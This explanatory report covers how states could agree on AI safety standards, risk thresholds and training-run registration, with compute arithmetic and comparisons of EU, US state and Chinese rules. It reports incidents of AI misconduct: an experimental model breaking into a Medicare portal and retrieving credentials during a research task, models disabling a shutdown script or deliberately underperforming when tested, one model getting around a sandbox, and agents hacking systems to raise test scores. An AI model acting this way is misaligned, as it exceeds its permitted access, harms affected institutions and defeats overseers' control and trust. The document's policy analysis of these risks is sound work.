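# How states could agree on shared AI safety standards and on registering training runs

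## What would states have to agree on, and through which bodies?

International AI safety standards are common rules on how developers test, report and control advanced AI models. Some governments already have national rules of this kind, and several have begun to compare them. A further proposal is to register training runs, the computations that produce or substantially change a model. Developers would register very large runs with an authority, and other governments would learn at least part of each entry. No such international register exists in 2026.

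States have a practical reason to want a register of training runs, because a company can train a model in one country that causes harm in another, whose government knows nothing of the run. This happened to Australia on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when an experimental model belonging to the US company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, while working on a research question about medical spending. In *How we will do better for Australia*, OpenAI (2026) apologised and said the event occurred during internal training and evaluation. The company had never meant to release the model, and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

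Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running Medicare uses for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email, three months after the break-in. The first report was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes that statement at length.

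The damage seems to have been slight, since OpenAI has found no sign that the model reached anyone's medical records. A register alone would not have helped much. The Australian government would have learned from it that a large training run was under way in the United States, but it needed a prompt incident report to learn about the Medicare portal. However, a rule that took effect only when a company puts a model on sale would not have covered this model at all.

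### What there is to agree on

Governments would need to agree on risk categories and risk thresholds. A risk category is a named kind of harm that developers have to assess, such as help with making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the level of capability or danger within a category at which someone has to respond, by reporting, adding safeguards or holding back a release. Categories are much easier to agree on than thresholds. Two governments might both list cyberattacks, but one might require a report as soon as a model can help an amateur break into a badly defended website, while the other requires one only when a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems unaided. A model that falls between these thresholds would have to be reported in the first country but not in the second.

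States would also have to agree on what information a developer provides. A notification is a single report that a model, run or incident meets a stated condition, while registration creates an entry that the authority keeps up to date. Updates matter because a developer may change a run's size, data and purpose in the months after planning it. The entry could include the developer's name, the expected amount of computation, the location of the computers, the planned tests, and how the developer will protect the finished model against theft.

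States would need a separate agreement on what information they share with each other, which office receives it, how quickly, and what the recipient may do with it. A developer may accept that its own authorities know the size of a run and still object to a foreign ministry knowing it. Security agencies have a similar worry about sharing test results, which can amount to instructions for misuse. The choice of office also matters more than it may seem, as the email to Medicare's tip-off address shows.

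### How large is a training run?

A register needs a rule for which training runs to include, and most proposals use size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which a computer feeds data to a model and adjusts its parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. A run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

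Anyone who knows two facts about a planned run can estimate that total with a standard rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. It then goes back through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. In many large models, only part of the network handles any given token, so only the active parameters, the ones used for that token, are counted.

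Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A larger one, with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, gives:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Both training runs exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Only the larger run exceeds 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in his first week back in office.

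These runs need a lot of hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would need nine or ten weeks for the smaller run and about 32 for the larger. In practice both would take longer, because real runs fall short of the rated speed. Newer chips shorten the time. Even so, whoever owns the computers would notice a run of this size, and the developer can calculate the total computation before starting. These are two of the reasons Heim and Koessler prefer computation to other measures as a first filter. They do not think it should decide which safeguards a model needs, since some large models carry little risk and some small ones carry a lot.

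States would have to agree on how to count training computation as well as on a threshold. Heim and Koessler found no standard method in 2024. They would count only pre-training, the main large run, and leave out later fine-tuning, which usually added about 1% and, in the largest case they knew of, about 14%. The recitals of the EU's AI Act instead count everything a developer does to improve the model before release. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 14% more afterwards, the total is 1.03 × 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26, the model would have to be registered in a country that counts the total but not in one that counts only pre-training. The case for counting pre-training alone has weakened since 2024, because developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training process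 rewards the successful ones.

Thresholds also become outdated. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. The document that sets the threshold has to allow for revision on that timescale, which affects which body should write it.

### Three routes to an agreement

The simplest body is a bilateral group, in which officials of two governments meet and both must consent to any decision. It can start quickly and bring together rivals that would not join a larger group. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported such a group in September, though its planned alert channel was still under development in mid-November, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes,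 2026). Bilateral groups usually produce a joint statement or a memorandum, which seldom legally binds either side. Ten governments relying only on such groups would need 45 separate arrangements to cover every pair, because a U.S. commitment to warn China, for example, would not extend to Australia.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country, usually a national standards institute and often a private association. Experts draft the standards, and many work for the companies that will later apply them. At ISO, a draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. No single government can therefore veto a standard, and none has to follow it. Standards from the European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, carry more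 legal weight. The EU can cite them in its Official Journal, and a company that follows a cited standard is then presumed to comply with the law.

The third route is a network of safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members work by technical consensus and publish non-binding guidance, such as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Most of their institutes could not promise more than guidance, because they test models and do not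 regulate companies. The EU is an exception because its AI Office, part of the European Commission, both takes part in the Network and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Memorandum, standard, law and treaty

These bodies produce different kinds of document, and much confusion about whether states have "agreed" on AI comes from treating the documents alike.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | What follows if someone ignores it |
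|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Governments or their agencies | As a rule nobody in law; the signatories have a political commitment | The other side complains or stops cooperating |
| Technical standard | Members of a standards body, by vote | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it | Nothing by itself; a company may lose a certificate or a customer |
| Law | A legislature | People and companies within its reach | Fines, orders, court cases |
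| Treaty | States, which sign and then usually ratify | The states that have joined it | Claims by other parties, through whatever procedure the treaty provides |

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, whatever the states call it. Officials who want to avoid legal duties therefore write that each side "intends to" do something, instead of the "shall" used in treaties.

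A working register of training runs that is shared across borders would need both national laws that make developers report and an agreement between governments about what to do with the reports. A treaty could oblige the United States to tell Australia about certain runs, but the US government would still need some domestic power to obtain the information from the developer. An Australian law could oblige a company that does business in Australia to report a break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry the company would support mandatory reporting of that kind. Such a law could not, however, oblige the US government to pass on what it knows.

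Binding agreements are slower to make and change than non-binding ones. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, and a ratified treaty is hard to amend. A treaty therefore suits a duty to warn better than it suits a figure that may be out of date within two years. A natural arrangement would put the duty in a treaty or a law and let a technical body revise the figure, though states would have to trust that body.

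### From Bletchley to the Network

The present institutions go back to a summit that the United Kingdom convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to a political declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about both deliberate misuse and loss of control, but each could still make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances". They also resolved to support an international research network on the safety of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute around the summit, and that month the US set up an institute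 of the same name within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised there to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for such risks and to present proposals at the French summit, but China did not join their statement. A smaller group of governments agreed to link their safety institutes, and the resulting network began work in November 2024. The French summit in February 2025 ended without common thresholds, and the US and British governments declined to sign its closing statement.

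By then governments were dropping the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports the claim by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In December 2025 the Network replaced "safety institutes" in its title with measurement, evaluation and science.

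By autumn 2026 the American institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This latest change matters less than it might appear, because the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one and implying no particular level of capability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces the definition.

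The institute's duties have changed more than the risks it studies. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to test for, and the first two were already central to the Bletchley text. But the institute also has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. That mandate is compatible with membership of a network about measurement, because governments can share a method for scoring a model's hacking ability and still decide separately which score, if any, calls for action. The turn to measurement may well have helped to keep the United States involved, but it also left no body clearly responsible for the thresholds that ministers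 promised in Seoul.

Even measurement needs staff and published results. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

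## How far do governments already describe AI risks in the same way?

Governments already use similar names for the worst dangers of advanced AI. The main Western and Chinese texts all cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They differ over manipulation, political content, social stability and bias. Even on the shared categories, they differ on how dangerous a model must be before anyone has to act.

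### Five texts, category by category

Five texts allow a fairly close comparison, though they differ greatly in legal force. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI). *California SB 53* (2025) is binding law, but only in that US state. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is guidance from TC260, a Chinese standards committee that works under the country's internet regulator. It came out in September 2026, a year after version 2.0.

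Researchers wrote the other two. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit institute, and the social enterprise Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In the International AI Safety Report 2026, more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio survey the evidence. Governments nominated many of its advisers, but the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as China Daily noted.

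| Risk | European Union | California | China | Shanghai framework | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developers must always assess it | Covered, if the model gives expert-level help | Covered | Covered | Covered, as malicious use |
| Cyberattack | Developers must always assess it | Covered only if no human supervises the attack | Covered, with or without a human attacker | Covered | Covered, as malicious use |
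| Loss of control | Developers must always assess it | Covered, if the model evades its developer or user | Covered | Covered | Covered, as a malfunction |
| Manipulation of beliefs | Developers must always assess it | Absent | Covered, partly as "cognitive warfare" | Covered | Covered, as malicious use |
| Political content | Absent | Absent | Covered | Absent from its tests | Absent |
| Social stability and jobs | Only as possible wider harm to society | Absent | Covered | Absent from its tests | Jobs only, as a systemic risk |
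| Bias | Only as a possible risk to fundamental rights | Absent | Covered | Absent from its tests | No section of its own |

The agreement on loss of control is perhaps the most surprising, because the subject was speculative a few years ago. The EU's definition mentions deception, self-replication and the pursuit of power. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China's 2024 framework already said that a future AI might copy itself and seek outside power, and the 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence could start this. In version 3.0, TC260 relies less on speculation and describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse.

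*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found a clear change in version 2.0, which pays more attention to misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Governments also agree to some extent on which models deserve a closer look. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, puts the thresholds for South Korea's rules and TC260's tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP, which is also California's threshold.

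Part of this agreement exists because the texts leave out some of what states themselves do with AI. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Tsinghua CISS, a security policy centre at a Beijing university, suggests the International AI Safety Report's three groups of risk as an agenda for talks between China and the United States, but it describes the first group as misuse by non-state actors. Two governments can agree that terrorists should not have AI help with a cyberattack much more easily than they can discuss their own hackers. An agreement built on these categories would probably cover little of what states themselves do with the models.

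### Manipulation, political content and bias

The word "manipulation" has different meanings in the EU's code and China's framework. In the EU's code, it refers to models distorting what people believe or do on a large scale, through deception or personal targeting, in ways that could damage elections. China's framework also covers false and manipulative content, but as a threat to the security of the state's ideology. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary on version 3.0 of the framework, lists cognitive warfare, the loss of cultural diversity and illegal information that threatens ideological security among the entries with no American counterpart.

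This difference can change how testers judge the same answer. For *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Chinese sample questions for safety testing place that subject under "undermining national unity". Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock reply with no information about any programme. A Chinese tester could record that as a pass, while a European tester might well consider it closer to a fault than a safeguard, because the model withheld harmless information for political reasons. If the two exchanged a single overall safety score, it would combine refusals to help with a virus and refusals to answer questions about Uyghur culture.

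Social stability is a broader version of the same problem. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, who said version 2.0 was meant to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. American and European texts treat long-term survival as a question about AI, but they treat social stability mostly as a matter for ordinary politics. TC260 also lists other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. The United States imposes such controls on China, so it could hardly sign a shared list that included them.

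On bias, the EU is closer to China than to California or Britain. China's TC260 lists algorithmic discrimination as a safety risk. The EU's code does not include discrimination among the four risks that developers must always assess, but it directs them to look for further risks to fundamental rights, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organisation, explains. Other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination directly. California's definition leaves it out, and the British institute stopped working on bias when it changed its name in 2025.

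These differences don't prevent agreement on the shared categories, since two governments can cooperate on bioweapons and ignore each other's views on content. Differences in priorities may cause more trouble. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* quotes Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, who thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and rank them. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as today's pressing concerns. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event, and researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the project. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* puts catastrophic risks, including loss of control, in a separate group that needs "forward-looking assessment" because so little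 is known about what would trigger them. The EU's code, by contrast, requires developers to assess loss of control now, for every model that falls under the rules.

The same work calls for a mapping of risks across frameworks, which is laborious because frameworks group risks differently. Under the work's own five groups, help with a biological weapon could belong to misuse and crime, which includes access to dangerous knowledge, or to catastrophic risks, which include the spread of dangerous capabilities. The EU has a single category for it. A crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another, would have to split or merge categories before an official in one country could find the right entry in another country's report.

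### What one cyber model would trigger

A hypothetical model illustrates the difference between agreeing on a category of risk and agreeing on a threshold. In tests, the model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software and writes working code to exploit it, but only when a person chooses the target and directs each step.

This model clearly falls under the EU code's cyber offence category, which covers help for human attackers. The developer has to place it on a scale of risk tiers. The tiers must describe measurable capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model can already do. If the result is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this must continue until every identified risk is acceptable. However, the developer writes the tiers and decides which of them is unacceptable. The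 EU's AI Office can challenge that decision, but the code gives no figure that the office could use to do so.

On a plain reading, the same model poses no catastrophic cyber risk under SB 53. The law's cyber clause covers only attacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and here a person supervises everything. A later version that could do the whole job alone would still count only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that enabled a hundred separate thefts of $20 million each might not count, despite $2 billion in total losses, because the damage threshold applies to each incident separately. If a model does meet this test, the developer again defines the capability thresholds and chooses the safeguards.

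China's framework covers both versions. Its section on cyber risk includes attackers who instruct a model in ordinary language and agents that attack by themselves, and it sets no minimum amount of damage for either. TC260 grades a system by where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and the response depends on that grade. The framework is guidance and does not bind developers. It may still matter in practice. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct.

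The Shanghai framework has the clearest steps. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. The laboratory applied these lines to a range of models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The cyber result is from July 2025 and does not show what the models of late 2026 can do. The Straits Times reports that a year later the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a closed test environment, at the British AI Security Institute.

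China's text becomes the best fit if the model acts without instructions, as OpenAI's did when it broke into the Medicare portal. It describes agents that form the intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task and break into other systems, and it mentions models that did so to improve their test scores. In the EU, the developer would have to consider the behaviour under both cyber offence and loss of control. In California, the lack of supervision satisfies the cyber clause, but the damage was slight, so the developer would have to judge whether similar behaviour could one day cause $1 billion in damage.

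Biology has the same gaps. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes one of the Shanghai framework's red lines, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which the framework pairs with two public tests. One consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and the other of practical research tasks. A model that gathers scattered scientific papers into a usable plan lowers a barrier, but its developer could cite SB 53's exclusion for information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Lawyers could disagree about whether the plan is "substantially similar" to the papers behind it.

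Since the EU and California both let developers set their own thresholds, two companies under the same law can also measure different things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for exactly the EU's four categories, so the European list has clearly influenced an American company. xAI's threshold for biology and chemistry instead measures how reliably the model refuses. It requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but almost always refuses would pass this threshold but fail one based on capability.

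The difference matters most when someone obtains the model itself. As TC260 points out, users of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can remove or weaken its safety mechanisms. Another government can then learn very little from a refusal rate measured before release, but a measurement of the model's knowledge remains useful. States that want to share test results would have to agree on what to measure before debating particular numbers.

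### The thresholds promised in Seoul

Governments did once set out to define thresholds together. Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 undertook to identify the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Their examples included meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability to evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

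These examples closely resemble the categories that the EU and California adopted in 2025. But a phrase such as "meaningful help" still needs a test and a score, and the ministers supplied neither. Neither the French summit nor any later meeting has supplied them. There were probably several reasons. Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were immature, and the US government had changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, with the new one taking a different view of regulation. A threshold also demands more of a government than a category does, because a government that accepts a threshold commits in advance to act when it is crossed, possibly against one of its own companies.

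Companies made more progress than governments on what they agreed to at Seoul. Their frameworks were to include the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers frameworks from twelve developers. In China, 17 companies made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. These were less specific than the Seoul commitments. A later set calls on signatories to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* interprets as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

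So the thresholds exist, but companies set them and can revise them. The EU and California have since made writing thresholds a legal expectation, but they still let developers decide what those thresholds are. There is a reasonable argument for this, because developers know their models best and a figure written into law would quickly become outdated. But it is a serious weakness for an international agreement. If the United States promised to warn Australia about any model above its developer's highest cyber tier, what it had promised would change whenever the developer edited its framework.

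### Red lines or graded levels

Many scientists think states should begin with a short list of things that no AI system may do or be able to do. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between prominent Chinese and Western researchers. They proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about its ability to do any of these things. More than 200 well-known scientists, politicians and others signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines when it began in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026, but no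 such agreement was close in autumn 2025.

Red lines are attractive because they require little agreement. Two governments can both ban AI help with a biological weapon without agreeing on how to rate the severity of a phishing outbreak. A ban is also easy to explain to the public and awkward to abandon when a company is about to violate it. It applies before any harm occurs, which matters when the harm could be irreversible.

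It is hard to decide whether a model has crossed the line. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues more generally that a prohibition written case by case would need an endless list of dangerous outputs, covering every wording and context, and it proposes drawing the lines around a model's patterns of reasoning instead. The IDAIS lines are broad enough to avoid such a list, but they are vague. By the summer of 2026, models had broken into real systems without instructions from a person, and honest experts could disagree about whether they had crossed the IDAIS line on cyberattacks. The break-in at Medicare did little damage, but the line is about what a system is able to do, and the same skill used on a bank might cause serious losses. A government with a national champion to protect would have a strong reason to choose the answer that suited its own interests.

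The consequence of crossing a red line makes this problem worse. In company frameworks, the developer must usually pause and make the system safe before going on, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) explains. A pause can cost a company a lot of money, and a state may think it would lose its lead over a rival. When the only available response has such serious downsides, people tend to argue about the evidence until it is too late for a pause to help.

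In September 2026, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) proposed a more gradual approach, with shared terms for risks and graded levels of response. CICIR is a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, so the proposal may be a sign of what Chinese officials might discuss, although it is not a government position. Shared terms would build on existing work, since the United States and the EU already have a joint list of AI terms. American commentators also see a need for a more precise shared understanding. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues that experts in China and the United States share only a very general understanding of harmful uses and should work out more precise common practices.

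Graded levels would let governments take small steps early. At a low level, an official might only make a phone call. A higher level could lead to a joint review of test results, and the top level could lead to a halt. The World Internet Conference has published a similar scheme, in which responses depend on how urgent a harm is and how far it could spread. Frequent, fast-moving harms call for quick containment, and slow ones for long-term monitoring. Under the scheme, where the damage could be wide and hard to undo, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. The scheme does not set these thresholds itself, so two governments could apply its four responses to entirely different models.

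The grades are also hard to match. China's framework has five grades, according to OhmyNews, and they depend partly on where and how widely people use a system. American and European tiers depend mainly on what the model can do. A powerful model that a company runs only in its own laboratory has hardly any users, so it could receive a modest grade in China and a very high tier in the United States. The model that broke into Medicare was one such model. A common scale would have to put capability first, at least for unreleased models, or it would miss some of the cases that most need a warning.

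Red lines and grades are compatible, and the Chinese research that uses both may be the best starting point. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes yellow lines as early warnings, so that a model gets stricter testing well before it reaches a prohibited capability. The Shanghai framework follows that design, and Concordia AI has since worked with the Chinese developer Z.AI on risk management for open-weight models, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). For two governments that distrust each other, agreeing on a yellow line is the more realistic first step, because it commits them only to talk and to test, and a false alarm does little harm. The agreement would need a named test with a score that both sides accept, which current texts lack.

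A warning at any agreed level would also need someone to respond to it. The World Internet Conference examined how 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, someone would first have to work out which office should handle the warning.

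## What must developers already tell governments about a training run?

A government can warn others about a training run only if it knows about the run. In late 2026 the European Union is the only large jurisdiction whose law requires developers to report a particular run before it ends. New York and Illinois will require large developers to register from January 2027, but not to list their runs. California, South Korea and China mostly learn about a model once it is finished or close to release, and the US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. A mandatory reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have come closer to a register of training runs than anything now in force.

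### The European Union's two-week notice

A model normally meets the condition for systemic risk in the European Commission's *Article 51* by passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) to notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition is met "or it becomes known that it will be met".

Those last words bring the deadline forward to the planning stage. According to Recital 112 of the Act, developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore call for developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins.

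The notice can be short. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of the computation. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to say where the computers are, how it will protect the model from theft or which tests it plans. The developer may also argue in the notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, which are hard to demonstrate while the model is still in training.

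Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training, testing and the computation used. They give this fuller information to the AI Office later, and only on request. The duty extends to much smaller models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* gives 10^23 FLOP as the Commission's guide to which models count as general-purpose.

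Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a safety framework, which they must complete within four weeks of the notification, and later a Model Report. The Model Report describes the model and how the developer trained it, sets out the risk assessments and any outside evaluations, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. The Commission therefore learns about the run early but receives most of the evidence on the model's dangers only at release.

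The public learns much less. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but it need not publish the notifications behind the list. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the documents that developers submit. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* includes the text that applies these rules to the duties on systemic-risk models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them.

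The EU AI Act has a gap for models that nobody intends to sell. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that a model like the one that broke into Medicare, which OpenAI never meant to release, required no notice to the Commission. The argument is weaker if the company relies on the model to provide its products, because recital 97 exempts purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights.

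### Three American states register companies, not runs

California, New York and Illinois all apply their laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model intending to use that much computation, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has started. A large developer must publish its general safety framework, and every developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. For most developers the report covers seven items, including the release date, the supported languages and the intended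 uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither list includes the amount of computation, so a reader can't tell from the report how far the model exceeds the threshold.

Only one regular reporting duty in California can apply to an unreleased model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. The law doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether the duty covers a model that is still in training and that no employees use for ordinary work.

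New York also requires registration, under a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state announced in September 2026 that registration would begin in November, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and the online portal has since opened. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register.

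The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to file a disclosure statement with its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for official questions. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or any of the information changes materially. A new training run doesn't change any of this information, so a registered company could start three runs above 10^26 operations in 2027 without updating its statement.

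A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50% or more, and many listed companies have none. The public can see which companies have filed, but not their contacts. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

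DIGIT could make the statement much more useful without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could perhaps ask for each run's expected size and start date. New York also has stricter rules than California for quarterly summaries. A company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends.

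Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its disclosure statement is much like New York's but needs renewal every year, starting in January 2027. The duty to publish a safety framework and a new duty to hire an independent auditor each year begin only in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

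The audit could uncover facts about training that developers don't have to report on any form. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The state receives a redacted version of the auditor's report, so a private auditor may know more about a company's models than the government that required the audit. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law, so it has little reason to examine a run that the law doesn't require anyone to report.

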